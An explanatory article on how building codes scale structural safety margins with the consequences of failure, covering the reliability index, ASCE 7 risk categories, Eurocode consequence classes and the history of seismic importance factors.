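# Scaling Safety Margins with the Consequences of Failure: Importance Factors, Reliability Classes and AI Limits

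## What a design margin is and how it relates to the chance of failure

Building codes set how strong a structure must be, and most of them require more strength where a failure would do more harm. A warehouse and a hospital on the same street face the same snow, wind and earthquakes, but the engineer designs the hospital for larger loads because it holds many people who cannot leave quickly and because the town will need it after a disaster. Under ASCE 7, the American standard for loads on buildings, and the Eurocodes, the common design standards of Europe, the engineer classifies a building by the harm its failure would do, and the class determines the extra strength.

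A structure's margin is the difference between the load engineers expect and the load at which the structure fails. The increment is the extra margin that comes with a higher class. Choosing the size of the increment is harder than it looks, and people who set limits on AI systems face a similar problem when they decide how far below a dangerous level to stay.

### Load and strength

A structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength, which does not necessarily mean that it collapses. Galambos (1981), in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a paper on the then-new American rules for steel, defines strength as the force at which a member reaches a stated limit, such as buckling, fracture or too much deflection.

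Engineers can't know in advance exactly how strong a structure will be or the greatest load it will face. Steel may be somewhat stronger or weaker than its specification, and no one knows how heavy the worst snow of the next fifty years will be. Older codes covered both uncertainties with a single factor of safety. Bruce Ellingwood, who led the American reform of these codes, gives an example in his retrospective, NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*. The stress in a member had to stay below 60 per cent of the stress at which it yields, a factor of 5/3. Code committees chose such factors by judgment and experience, and no one knew what risk of failure they left.

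Modern codes divide the margin into parts. The first comes from the characteristic value, a deliberately cautious figure taken from the statistics. For a material, it is usually the strength that 95 per cent of specimens exceed. For wind or snow, it is often the load that the yearly maximum stays below in 98 years out of 100. The engineer then multiplies the characteristic load by a partial factor, divides the characteristic strength by another, and checks that the reduced strength is at least as great as the increased load. *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020), a draft note on how code-writers set their safety targets, uses European partial factors of 1.35 for a structure's own weight, 1.5 for variable loads such as wind, and 1.5 for the strength of concrete.

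Köhler's figures also show how much of the margin comes from the characteristic values and how much from the partial factors. If a concrete member carries only wind, and the yearly maximum wind load has a standard deviation of 40 per cent of its mean, the characteristic load is about twice that mean, and the partial factor raises it to about three times the mean. Concrete strength with a standard deviation of 17 per cent of its mean has a characteristic value of about three quarters of the mean, and dividing by the partial factor of 1.5 leaves half. The mean strength is therefore roughly six times the mean yearly maximum load. The characteristic values contribute a factor of about 2.7 and the partial factors only 2.25, so the partial factors account for less than half of the margin.

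A load with a 1 in 50 chance of being exceeded in any year has a return period of 50 years. The name misleads people, because such loads do not occur at regular intervals. The probability that the load is exceeded at least once in 50 years is about 64 per cent. For a load with a 1,000-year return period, the probability over the same 50 years is about 5 per cent.

The last ingredient is dispersion, the spread of an uncertain quantity relative to its size. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Galambos gives values between 0.11 and 0.16 for the strength of common steel members, 0.10 for dead load (the weight of the building itself), 0.25 for live load (people, furniture, goods), 0.26 for snow and 0.37 for wind. The figures for live load, snow and wind are for the largest load in fifty years. The dispersion is 0.73 for the largest snow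 load in a single year, because single winters vary far more than fifty-year maxima do.

### The reliability index

Failure probabilities for buildings are small and awkward to compare, so engineers convert them to a reliability index, β. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international body that publishes a model code for probabilistic design, defines the index in *Reliability* as β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f), where P_f is the probability of failure and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. The failure probability is the area under a bell curve more than β standard deviations from the mean on one side.

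| β | Failure probability | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.023 | 44 |
| 2.5 | 0.0062 | 160 |
| 3.0 | 0.0013 | 740 |
| 3.5 | 0.00023 | 4,300 |
| 3.8 | 0.000072 | 14,000 |
| 4.2 | 0.000013 | 75,000 |
| 4.7 | 0.0000013 | 770,000 |
| 5.2 | 0.0000001 | 10 million |

Galambos gives a rule of thumb that raising β by one divides the probability of failure by very roughly ten. The reduction is larger in the range that matters for buildings, where raising β from 3 to 4 divides the probability by about 43 and raising it from 4 to 5 divides it by about 110.

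A β value means little without the period it covers. For ordinary structures, the Eurocode recommends a β of 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years, which are meant to express the same requirement. If the chance of failure is 1.3 in a million each year, and the years are independent, the chance over 50 years is about 65 in a million, which is a β of 3.8. The American committee whose work Galambos describes aimed for a β of 3.0 under gravity loads, using 50-year maximum loads. That target should be compared with the Eurocode's 50-year value of 3.8. Comparing it with the one-year value of 4.7 would greatly exaggerate the difference.

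Even the conversion between the two European figures is unreliable, because the years are not independent. De Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, point out that the same structure stands in every year, so a bridge that was built weak is weak from the start. They calculated the yearly reliability of a concrete bridge with a required β of 4.3 over 100 years, leaving out decay and traffic growth. Its worst year had a β of 4.9, where independent years would have given 5.2. The probability of failure in that year is about five times the yearly average. The worst year comes at the start of the bridge's life, because a bridge that has carried traffic for decades is less likely to be one of the weak ones.

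Köhler finds that one can treat the years as independent when at least half of the uncertainty comes from quantities that change from year to year, chiefly the variable load. This may be true of a light roof in a windy place, but it usually isn't true of a heavy concrete bridge.

### A formula that links the margin to β

The link between margin and probability becomes simple if both load and strength follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves. Write R for the mean strength, S for the mean load, and V_R and V_S for their dispersions. Then, approximately,

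β = ln(R/S) / √(V_R² + V_S²)

The numerator is the margin on a logarithmic scale and the denominator is the combined uncertainty, so β is the number of standard deviations the margin covers.

The base case is a member whose mean strength is three times its mean load, with V_R = 0.15, near the upper end of Galambos's range for steel, and V_S = 0.25, his figure for live load. Dividing the natural logarithm of 3 (1.099) by the square root of 0.15² + 0.25² (0.292) gives a β of about 3.77 and a failure probability of about 8 in 100,000. Because the live-load figure describes a fifty-year maximum, this β is for fifty years, and it is close to the European value of 3.8.

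Galambos applied the same formula to a steel beam over two spans, sized under one part of the old American rules. The beam's mean strength was 6,065 kip-inches (an American unit of bending moment) and its mean load effect was 2,333, a ratio of 2.6. That ratio is lower than in the base case, yet β was 5.6. The difference comes from the dispersions, which were 0.13 for strength and only 0.11 for load. The load varied little because about two thirds of it was the weight of the building, which engineers can predict well. The new rules would allow a lighter beam, with a ratio of about 1.8 and a β of 3.5. An engineer can therefore judge rather little from a safety factor alone, since a factor of 3 against an erratic load can leave more risk than a factor of 2 against a steady one.

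The formula replaces ln(1 + V²) with V², a simplification shown in *ETL 1110-2-547*, a technical letter of the US Army Corps of Engineers. The two hardly differ when dispersions are small. In the base case, the full expression gives a β of 3.88 instead of 3.77. The short formula is exact if R and S are medians and the dispersions are standard deviations of the logarithms.

### Three ways to grade by consequence

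A committee that wants the hospital to be safer than the warehouse can go about it in three ways.

A code can multiply the load. The engineer calculates the same snow or earthquake load for both buildings, then multiplies the hospital's by a fixed factor, which American codes call an importance factor and the Eurocode calls a consequence factor. This is easy to write down and check, but the safety it adds depends on the dispersion. In the formula, multiplying the required strength by k raises β by ln(k) divided by the combined uncertainty, so an extra 10 per cent adds about 0.33 in the base case and less where the load is more erratic.

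Or it can choose a rarer design event, so that the engineer designs the hospital for a load with a longer return period than the one used for the warehouse. The increment then depends on how fast the load grows with its return period. De Vries and colleagues give the example of traffic on a motorway bridge with a 50-metre span. The heaviest load expected in a typical year is about 50 kilonewtons per metre, and the load with a return period of 12,500 years is about 75, only 50 per cent more. On their fitted curve, going from a 50-year load to a 500-year load adds about 10 per cent. For this kind of load, then, making the return period ten times longer has nearly the same effect as applying a multiplier of 1.1. The same tenfold step adds much more when rare loads are much larger than common ones.

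The third way is to set a lower target for the probability of failure. JCSS's *Target Reliability* places industrial buildings, the nearest entry to a warehouse, among structures with moderate consequences of failure and hospitals among those with large ones. At a normal cost of safety measures, its one-year target β is 4.2 for industrial buildings and 4.4 for hospitals, or about 10 and 5 failures in a million a year. This comes closest to what people care about, but few design offices calculate failure probabilities, so somebody must first convert the targets into factors.

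A committee can combine these methods. An annex to EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets out the basis of design, has separate headings for grading by β and grading through the partial factors, as the contents of BSI's *Eurocode* (2002), its British edition, show. The annex also covers the supervision of design and inspection during construction, which address mistakes without changing the margin. The three ways of grading the margin need not agree. A multiplier does not set the failure probability, and a return period sets only how rare the design load is. A structure designed for a 1,000-year load does not have a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, because the partial factors and cautious strength values add margin.

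### What a computed probability means

The base-case failure probability of 8 in 100,000 is uncertain because it depends on the formula and the load distribution used. The full lognormal expression, with the same means and dispersions, gives about 5 in 100,000. If the load on the same structure instead follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability rises to about 15 in 100,000, because the Gumbel's upper tail is heavier than the lognormal's at this dispersion. The Gumbel is a standard model for the largest of many values, and Galambos lists it for maximum live load. Determining which distribution is right would require measurements of loads so rare that hardly anyone has recorded them.

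Köhler therefore objects to treating a failure probability as a property of a structure, like its height, and regards it as an attribute of the analysis that depends on the analyst's assumptions. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, a doctoral thesis on partial factors, likewise separates the nominal probability, which is calculated from models, from the failure rate, which is found by counting the structures that failed. The failure rate can be lower than the nominal probability because many design equations contain what he calls hidden safety, where a simplified model overstates the load and the real structure is safer than the calculation implies. It can also be higher, because the JCSS targets exclude failures from human error or ignorance and refer to structures as designed, not as built. Galambos himself, reviewing newer data in *Reliability of the Member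 Stability Criteria in the 2005 AISC Specification* (2006), calls the reliability indices "notional".

The numbers can still be useful for comparing designs. Köhler argues that even leaving out human error may do little harm when a committee chooses how much strength to require. The best choice depends on how much each addition of strength lowers the failure probability, and gross errors raise the total probability without much changing that reduction. For example, if the designer left out a load altogether, the building may well fall down whether or not it has 10 per cent more strength. The argument seems right for blunders of that size. It is weaker for modest mistakes, such as an underestimate of 15 per cent, because a larger margin can save the building in those cases, and the calculation understates what the extra strength is worth.

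## The classes and factors in American and European building codes

ASCE 7 and the Eurocodes both require more margin for a hospital than for an office block, but they add it to different loads. A six-storey hospital with an emergency department and a six-storey office block where 800 people work serve as hypothetical examples for comparing them.

### Risk categories in ASCE 7

ASCE 7 has four risk categories. Category I is for buildings whose failure would endanger few people, such as barns and small storage sheds. Category III is for buildings whose failure would be a substantial hazard to life, usually because they hold many people. Category IV is mainly for essential facilities, which a town needs after a disaster. Category II covers everything else, including most homes, shops and offices.

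City of Tampa's *Risk Category Designations* reproduces the list from an older edition of the International Building Code. Category III includes public assembly halls that can hold more than 300 people, schools that can hold more than 250, colleges that can hold more than 500, and most other buildings that can hold more than 5,000. It also includes facilities that store enough toxic or explosive material to threaten the public. Category IV includes hospitals with surgery or emergency treatment, fire and police stations, emergency shelters, air traffic control towers, and the pumps that maintain water pressure for firefighting. The hospital therefore belongs in Category IV, and the office block belongs in Category II unless it holds more than 5,000 people.

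The current edition of ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*, dates from 2022. It becomes binding when a building code adopts it, and ASCE disclaims any authority to enforce it. The International Building Code is a model code that American states and cities adopt, often with amendments. Its own table of risk categories takes precedence over the one in ASCE 7 because, according to the ASCE commentary quoted in *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes Risk Categories (IBC Chapter 16)* (Showalter and Hyde, 2024), acceptable risk is a question of public policy and not just a technical one. A city can alter the table when it adopts the code, and an owner can choose a higher category than the table requires.

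Until 2010 the standard called these groups "occupancy categories" and listed building types under each. *The Performance Basis for ASCE 7-10* (Modern Steel Construction, 2010), by the engineer who chaired the responsible task committee, explains that the committee changed the name and dropped the list because the harm from a failure depends on more than a building's use. For example, a water-treatment plant that serves thousands of people and has no backup should be in a higher category than one of many plants in a connected system.

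A change of category can matter more for a particular building than any revision of the factors. Showalter and Hyde report that the 2024 building code moved nearly all hospitals and nursing homes to Category IV, including some that had been in Category II, because patients cannot leave by themselves and repairs after an earthquake can take months. Most jails moved up for similar reasons. Large parking garages moved down. The code assumes one person for every 200 square feet of garage, so a garage of more than a million square feet counted as holding over 5,000 people and could be placed in Category III, even though its drivers were unlikely to all be inside during an earthquake.

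A building with several uses takes the highest category among them unless its parts are structurally separate. Even a separate wing goes into Category IV if it contains a hospital's required exit or emergency power.

### A factor for earthquakes, maps for wind and snow

ASCE 7 once graded wind, snow, ice and earthquake loads with importance factors. Only the earthquake factor still separates the categories.

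| Risk category | Earthquake factor, current | Snow factor, dropped in 2022 | Wind factor, dropped in 2010 | Return period of the current wind map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 300 years |
| II | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 700 years |
| III | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 1,700 years |
| IV | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 3,000 years |

The earthquake factor multiplies the force for which the engineer designs the frame. This force is already well below the force on a building that stays elastic, because codes allow a reduction for frames that can bend a long way without breaking. For the most ductile steel frames, ASCE 7 divides the elastic force by 8. With a factor of 1.5, the hospital's engineer in effect divides it by about 5.3, so the frame begins to yield only under stronger shaking and should suffer less damage. Category IV also has stricter rules for pipes, ceilings and equipment, because a hospital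 needs water and power after an earthquake as well as a sound frame. Categories II and III have the same rules for these parts.

The older method for wind used one map for all buildings, with an importance factor for each category. Unified Facilities Criteria's *UFC 3-310-01* (2005), a set of rules for American military buildings, lists factors of 0.87 for Category I, 1.00 for Category II and 1.15 for Category III. In 2010 the ASCE committee replaced the factors with separate maps, each giving the wind speed for a different return period. Categories III and IV shared the 1,700-year map until the 2016 edition gave Category IV its own. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?*, the aim was to make the risk of failure more consistent across hazards.

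The increase in design load from Category III to Category IV now depends on the hazard, as the article's figures for Mayfield, a Kentucky town that a tornado devastated in December 2021, show. The ordinary design wind speeds there are 113 miles per hour for Category III and 118 for Category IV. Because wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, the higher category adds about 9 per cent to the pressure. The 2022 edition also has tornado maps, which apply only to these two categories. For a building of 40,000 square feet, the tornado speeds with the same two return periods are 82 and 101 miles per hour, and that difference in speed alone raises the pressure by 52 per cent.

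Designers must use whichever load is worse. In the article's analysis of a low, flat-roofed building in Mayfield, ordinary wind governs the uplift at the roof edge in Category III, but in Category IV the tornado uplift is 24 per cent above that from ordinary wind. Combined with the 9 per cent, this raises the uplift by about 35 per cent between the categories, and most of the increase comes from a hazard that the code ignores in Category II. But the provisions cover only the weaker tornadoes. Winds like those of December 2021 have a return period of roughly 100,000 years at any one site in the town.

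The committee changed its treatment of snow more radically in 2022. Earlier editions multiplied the 50-year snow load by a load factor of 1.6 and then by the importance factor. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* describes the replacement, which derives the load from a target reliability. Bean and colleagues fitted a distribution to the records of nearly 8,000 snow stations. For each station, they simulated a steel roof beam and found the design load that would give the beam that reliability. They repeated this for every risk category, which produced four maps and made importance factors for snow unnecessary.

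The ratio between the maps varies from place to place because the same rise in β requires more extra strength where the load is more variable. In the lognormal formula, with Galambos's dispersions of 0.26 for the fifty-year snow maximum and 0.13 for the strength of steel, raising β by 0.5 requires 16 per cent more strength if one ignores the roof's own weight. Where winters vary more and the snow dispersion is 0.6, it requires 36 per cent more. The old factor of 1.2 for Category IV therefore raised a hospital's β by more than 0.5 in the steadier climate and by much less in the more variable one.

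The same reasoning changed the loads for ordinary buildings. Baltimore's Category II snow load, including the load factor, rose from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot. Much of the city's winter precipitation falls as rain or soon melts, but several heavy storms during a cold spell could leave deep snow. Minneapolis gets moderately high snow every year and is at less risk from an exceptional year, so loads in similar cities may fall. Across the country, the total design load on a flat roof rose by an average of 5 per cent.

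Stormwater's *ASCE updates ASCE/SEI 7-22 standard to protect against 500-year flood events* (2023) reports a supplement that now ties flood loads to the risk category too, and replaces the 100-year flood with the 500-year flood as the reference.

### American targets by category and type of failure

ASCE 7 also has a table of target reliabilities for loads other than earthquakes. According to Modern Steel Construction, these figures had been the notional basis of the load factors for many years before the committee published them in 2010. An engineer can use them to show that a design outside the ordinary rules is reliable enough, if the local authority agrees. In the table below, the number in brackets is the target for failures per million per year.

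| Type of failure | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sudden nor widespread | 2.5 (125) | 3.0 (30) | 3.25 (12.5) | 3.5 (5) |
| Sudden or widespread | 3.0 (30) | 3.5 (5) | 3.75 (2) | 4.0 (0.7) |
| Sudden and widespread | 3.5 (5) | 4.0 (0.7) | 4.25 (0.25) | 4.5 (0.1) |

The 2010 article gives 50 per million in two of the cells with a β of 3.5. This is evidently a misprint for 5, which fits that β and agrees with the corresponding cell in the bottom row. The β values cover fifty years and the probabilities cover one, so dividing the fifty-year probability for a β of 3.0 by fifty gives roughly 30 per million.

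Moving from Category II to Category IV raises the target β by 0.5 in every row. Going from a slow, local failure to a sudden and widespread one raises it by 1.0. A connection in the office block that could snap without warning has the same target, 3.5, as a beam in the hospital that would sag visibly before failing. The rows grade by consequence, as the columns do, because people can leave a building that is sagging and a local failure harms fewer of them.

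These targets apply to the failure of a single member, such as a beam that starts to yield, which seldom brings down a building. The earthquake targets are probabilities of collapse under very rare shaking, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

### Consequence classes in the Eurocodes

EN 1990:2002 has three consequence classes, each with a matching reliability class.

| Consequence class | Reliability class | Examples | Target β, 50 years | Target β, one year | Consequence factor K_FI |
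|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | RC1 | Farm stores, greenhouses | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| CC2 | RC2 | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| CC3 | RC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 5.2 | 1.1 |

The fifty-year targets correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 2,000, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 120,000. The consequence factor multiplies the partial factors on loads that work against the structure. In CC3, the factor on the structure's own weight rises from 1.35 to 1.485, and the factor on variable loads rises from 1.5 to 1.65. Loads that help hold the structure down get no increase. All of this is in an informative annex, so each country decides whether and how to apply it.

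EN 1990 does not mention hospitals among its examples, but the list in EN 1991-1-7, the Eurocode for accidental loads, places hospitals of more than three storeys in CC3 and offices of up to fifteen storeys in CC2. The six-storey hospital is therefore in CC3 and the office block in CC2.

EN 1998, the Eurocode for earthquake design, has its own importance classes, I to IV, with recommended factors of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on the earthquake load. Ordinary buildings are in class II, schools and assembly halls in class III, and hospitals, fire stations and power plants in class IV. Classes III and IV separate buildings that would kill many people if they fell from buildings that the town needs afterwards. ASCE 7 makes this distinction for every natural hazard, but under the Eurocodes a concert hall and a hospital can share CC3 and its factor of 1.1 for snow and wind.

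### The second generation

The European standards committee is replacing the whole set of Eurocodes. *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the EN 1990 subcommittee, describes the changes. EN 1990 now has one part for new structures and another for existing ones, and two more consequence classes, CC0 below CC1 and CC4 above CC3.

A 2020 draft, from the committee whose secretariat BSI provides, defines the classes in two columns. Loss of life runs from "very low" in CC0 to "extreme" in CC4, and economic, social or environmental harm runs from "insignificant" to "huge". The more severe of the two decides the class. CC0 can include parts such as partitions and suspended ceilings, and designers may use other rules for it. The Eurocodes do not fully cover the new top class, CC4, whose structures can need additional provisions. Grading by fixed factors still ends at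 CC3, so someone has to decide case by case what a CC4 structure needs.

National authorities set the target reliability in the new edition, with a fifty-year β of 3.8 as the central reference. Formichi quotes a 2024 background report by Vrouwenvelder and colleagues, who found that the usual partial factors of 1.35 and 1.5 meet that target on average. Meeting it more evenly would have required factors of 1.20 for permanent loads and, for variable loads, 1.60 for people and goods, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. They advised caution about such a large change because the theory was open to question, existing buildings had no record of failure that called for it, and the cost could be large.

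Moving a light roof from CC2 to CC3 raises the partial factor on snow from 1.5 to 1.65. By the report's calculation, the same roof would need a factor far above 1.65 to reach even the CC2 target. Depending on which load governs, some ordinary buildings may therefore need a larger increase to meet their own target than the code adds between the two classes.

For earthquake design, the new edition of Eurocode 8 abolishes the separate importance classes. It divides CC3 into CC3a, which replaces importance class III, and CC3b, which replaces class IV (Bisch, 2025, *What are the important changes in the new Eurocode 8?*). The main check is that a building can still carry its own weight, though it may be significantly damaged. The suggested values for this check are as follows.

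| Class | Return period | Factor on the earthquake load |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 250 years | 0.8 |
| CC2 | 475 years | 1.0 |
| CC3a | 800 years | 1.2 |
| CC3b | 1,600 years | 1.5 |

The hospital's factor rises from 1.4 to 1.5, the same as in ASCE 7. The two columns express the same choice in different ways, and a country may change either. Apart from rounding, each factor is the cube root of the ratio of the return period to 475 years. This assumes that shaking grows with the return period at one standard rate. Where earthquakes are infrequent, rare shaking tends to exceed common shaking by a larger ratio, and a factor of 1.5 then gives less protection than designing for the 1,600-year earthquake.

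Adoption was still at an early stage in October 2026. In Britain the first-generation Eurocodes remain the standard for construction, and BSI will withdraw them on 30 March 2028. Buildwise, the Belgian building research centre, says engineers can apply the new EN 1990 only once Belgium has published its national annex, which sets out the country's own values. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre scheduled webinars for October and November 2026 on the technical background to the main changes. DIBt, the German building authority, says the new classes link the probability of failure more strongly to its consequences, and that member states can adjust this link through their annexes.

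### Denmark's choices

Denmark's annex to the first generation shows how large the adjustments can be. Danish Standards' *National Annex to Eurocode 0* (2021) keeps the consequence factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 but lowers the reliability targets. The minimum one-year β is 3.8 in CC1, 4.3 in CC2 and 4.7 in CC3, compared with 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2 in EN 1990. For CC2, this allows a yearly failure probability of about 9 in a million, compared with 1.3 in a million under EN 1990. Bygningsreglementet's *Nationalt anneks til Eurocode 0* (2024), a revision that took effect in January 2024, did not change these values.

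The Danish annex prescribes a Gumbel distribution for variable loads, which gives a lower β than a lognormal distribution would. Some of the gap between the targets may therefore come from the method, so the gap alone does not show that Danish buildings are less safe.

Denmark also puts more buildings in the top class. Homes and offices belong in CC3 if people often use them and the top floor is more than 12 metres above the ground, which an office building usually reaches at about five storeys. The six-storey office block, an ordinary CC2 building under EN 1990, is therefore in CC3 in Denmark. Its one-year target is still 4.7, the value EN 1990 recommends for offices, because Denmark sets a lower target for CC3 than EN 1990 does.

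Location can also decide the class. The same large silo is in CC3 near a town and in CC1 far from any town, so its consequence factor may be 1.1 or 0.9. The engineer can often place secondary parts of a building, such as balconies and stairways, in a lower class than the main frame.

### The hospital and the office block side by side

The systems differ most under everyday loads. ASCE 7 multiplies a floor's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of the people and furniture on it by 1.6, while EN 1990 uses 1.35 and 1.5. The Danish annex uses 1.0 and 1.5 for this combination, before applying the consequence factor.

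| | Office block | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **ASCE 7** | Category II | Category IV |
| Design load on the floor | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Wind map | 700 years | 3,000 years |
| Earthquake factor | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **EN 1990 and EN 1998, recommended values** | CC2 | CC3 |
| Design load on the floor | 2.85 | 3.14 |
| Factor on wind and snow | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Earthquake factor, first generation | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Earthquake factor, second generation | 1.0 | 1.5 |
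| **Danish annex to EN 1990** | CC3 | CC3 |
| Design load on the floor | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The floor loads are useful for comparing the two buildings under one code, but they do not show which code is safer, because codes also differ in their starting loads and in how much they reduce material strength. Denmark, for instance, has its own partial factors for strength.

Under ASCE 7, the hospital's floor gets no extra margin for people, furniture and its own weight, because the risk category changes only the loads from natural hazards. Yet the American table of targets also covers dead and live loads, and for these it sets target β values of 3.5 in Category IV and 3.0 in Category II. The ordinary load factors don't differ between the categories, so an engineer who follows them gets the same nominal reliability for a floor in either category.

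This makes sense for a hospital if the main purpose of Category IV is to keep it open after a storm or an earthquake, since neither adds weight to the floors. It is harder to defend for Category III. A packed assembly hall is in that category because so many people would die if it failed, and the weight of the crowd could cause the failure. The Eurocode factor of 1.1 covers that case, although it adds only 10 per cent.

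Denmark puts both buildings in CC3, so they have the same consequence factor, but the checking requirements differ. A hospital needs a design review by an outside party if it has more than five storeys, while an office block needs one only above fifteen.

Where ASCE 7 and EN 1990 grade buildings by a reliability target, both raise β by 0.5 from an office to a hospital. This step reduces the risk by a larger factor in Europe, because the targets there start higher. Going from 3.0 to 3.5 in ASCE 7 divides the fifty-year failure probability by about 6, and going from 3.8 to 4.3 in EN 1990 divides it by more than 8.

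## Where the first factors came from

Histories of the building codes explain well why hospitals got extra strength, but they give much less explanation of why the American earthquake factor is 1.5 rather than 1.3 or 2, or why the reliability index β should be 0.5 higher for one class of building than for the class below it. Some of these amounts came from committee judgment, and others seem to have been chosen because they were round numbers.

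### The hospitals lost in 1971

On 9 February 1971, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck the San Fernando Valley, on the edge of Los Angeles, and two hospitals collapsed. The earthquake killed 64 people, nearly all of them patients or employees in those hospitals, according to the *Seismic Compliance Program and Product Report* (2021) from OSHPD, the state office that regulated hospital construction in California.

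The legislature passed a hospital safety law in 1972. It applied to hospitals built on or after 7 March 1973, so it is usually dated to 1973. The law was meant to keep hospitals operating after an earthquake, not just to prevent their collapse. OSHPD explains that moving seriously ill patients can harm or kill them, and that tents and field hospitals are a poor substitute for a working hospital when many people are injured.

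The law was intended to make hospitals resist earthquakes, gravity and wind "insofar as practical", a strict aim with no number attached. Much of the protection came from oversight rather than strength. The state reviews every design, inspects the work continuously and has the materials tested. Existing hospitals were exempt. Legislators assumed that owners would replace them in time, but many were still in use years later.

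The law therefore settled that hospitals should be safer than other buildings, and left engineers to decide by how much.

### The importance factor of 1976

The engineers who chose the first factors were mostly volunteers in the Structural Engineers Association of California. Their recommendations, known as the Blue Book, served as the earthquake chapter of the Uniform Building Code, an earlier American model code. *SEAOC Blue Book* (Diebold, Moore and colleagues, 2008) gives the formula from the first edition of 1959. The sideways design force was the building's weight multiplied by a factor for the earthquake zone, a factor for the type of frame, and a coefficient that depended on how slowly the building sways, with no factor for the building's use.

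The 1976 edition of the Uniform Building Code added an importance factor to this product. Diebold and colleagues list it among the changes that followed the San Fernando earthquake, along with a new highest earthquake zone and a soil factor. According to a State of Oregon history of building codes, it raised the design forces for essential facilities and for buildings with many occupants. Hamburger (2016), who then chaired the ASCE 7 committee, recalls in *Seismic Design Value Maps Past, Present and Future* that code writers in the 1970s concluded that some structures were more important than others and should be stronger. These accounts explain why a factor was added, but none gives a calculation of its size.

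The way the committee worked makes it less likely that the first factors were calculated. Ten delegates from four regional associations voted on the Blue Book, and they had long proposed only changes that had consensus support across the state. Many Californian engineers had learned from inspecting earthquake damage, so the consensus may well have been a good one. But it is hard to check afterwards, because committee members don't need to write down a derivation for a number they all find reasonable.

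Diebold and colleagues report that the 1982 national load standard, the predecessor of ASCE 7, took its earthquake requirements from the Blue Book, as did two other model codes. Agreement on a factor among several American codes of that period is therefore weak evidence that the factor is right.

Engineers usually say the importance factor for essential facilities was 1.5 in 1976, 1.25 from 1988 and 1.5 again by about 2000. The last value is well documented, because STRUCTURE magazine (2006) prints the table from the 2005 edition of ASCE 7, with 1.25 for Category III and 1.5 for Category IV. The evidence for the two earlier values is weaker. Even if they are right, the 1988 cut did not necessarily make hospitals weaker, because the earthquake chapter was completely rewritten that year and the factor multiplied a different base load. *New Seismic Building Codes Being Drafted by Engineers*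 (Los Angeles Times, October 1985) reported that the coming Blue Book would require extra review and seismic testing of designs for essential and crowded buildings. The committee may have accepted a lower factor in return for this extra checking, but that is a guess.

### More detailing instead of more force

Leading engineers concluded from the 1971 earthquake that the code needed a larger overhaul than its normal revision cycle allowed. The Californian association set up a separate body for this, the Applied Technology Council (ATC), which published *Tentative Provisions for the Development of Seismic Regulations for Buildings*, usually called ATC 3-06, in 1978.

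ATC 3-06 sorted buildings into three groups by the harm their failure would do. The group determined a building's detailing, which is the arrangement of reinforcement and connections that lets a frame bend a long way without breaking, but did not change the design force. The top group was for essential facilities such as fire stations and hospitals with emergency treatment. The middle group was for buildings with many occupants, or with occupants who could not easily get out, and was much wider than Category III is today. It included assembly rooms for 100 people and offices of more than four storeys, so the six-storey office block from the earlier comparison would have been in it, although ASCE 7 now classes that block as an ordinary building.

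This approach made sense in a country where many regions have few earthquakes. Ordinary buildings there had no special detailing, so requiring it for hospitals was a real improvement. In New Zealand every building already needed special detailing, so extra strength was the obvious remaining way to make a hospital safer. David Elms, a professor of civil engineering in Christchurch, made this comparison in a paper that is also the clearest early criticism of the factors.

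### New Zealand's two factors

New Zealand's loading code of 1976 had an importance factor for buildings that society needs and a separate risk factor for buildings whose failure could kill many people at once. The importance factor was 1.6 for essential facilities. The risk factor was 1.1 for assembly halls and buildings with more than 1,000 people, 2.0 for gas and petrol distribution in towns, and 3.0 for structures that hold toxic liquids, gases or molten metal. If a building qualified for both factors, the engineer had to multiply them.

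In *Reliability-Based Risk Factors* (March 1980), Elms objected to multiplying the two factors. They had distinct purposes, so a building strong enough for the higher factor was already strong enough for the lower one, and neither purpose justified the multiplied result. He also found the purposes less separate than the code implied, because losing a hospital after an earthquake causes deaths too. He recommended a single factor for all the consequences of failure, which is how ASCE 7's risk categories now work.

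Elms also thought the numbers had been chosen "on the basis of engineering judgement only". The one exception he knew of was Mexico's 1976 code, whose factor of 1.3 for essential facilities came from a cost optimisation. He called that value surprisingly low.

To find out what the New Zealand numbers implied, he calculated the reliability of a beam in a three-storey concrete frame during a severe earthquake. Raising β by one required about 38 per cent more earthquake load in the design, and dividing the failure probability by ten required an increase in β of about 1.05. From these he derived a rule in which P is the number by which the failure probability should be divided and R is the factor needed:

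R = 1 + 0.45 log₁₀ P

The 0.45 is slightly too high. Elms multiplied 1.38 by 1.05 to get 1.45, but should have scaled only the increase of 0.38, which gives 1.40. The results are still useful as rough guides.

| Factor | Failure probability divided by (Elms's rule) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.25 | 3.6 |
| 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 13 |
| 1.6 | 22 |
| 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 | 49 |
| 2.0 | 167 |
| 3.0 | 27,800 |

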